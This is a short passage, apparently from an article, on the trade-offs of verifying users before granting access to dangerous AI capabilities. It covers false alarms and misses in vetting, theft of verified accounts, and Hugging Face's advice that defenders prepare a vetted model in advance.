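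Checking applicants produces false alarms when a strict process turns away small firms and independent researchers who can't document their work, and misses when a lax one admits people with false credentials. A verified account is also worth stealing because it unlocks the most dangerous capabilities, so the company still needs to monitor it. Verification takes time that an organization under attack doesn't have. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own computers before an incident, and the same applies to getting verified.
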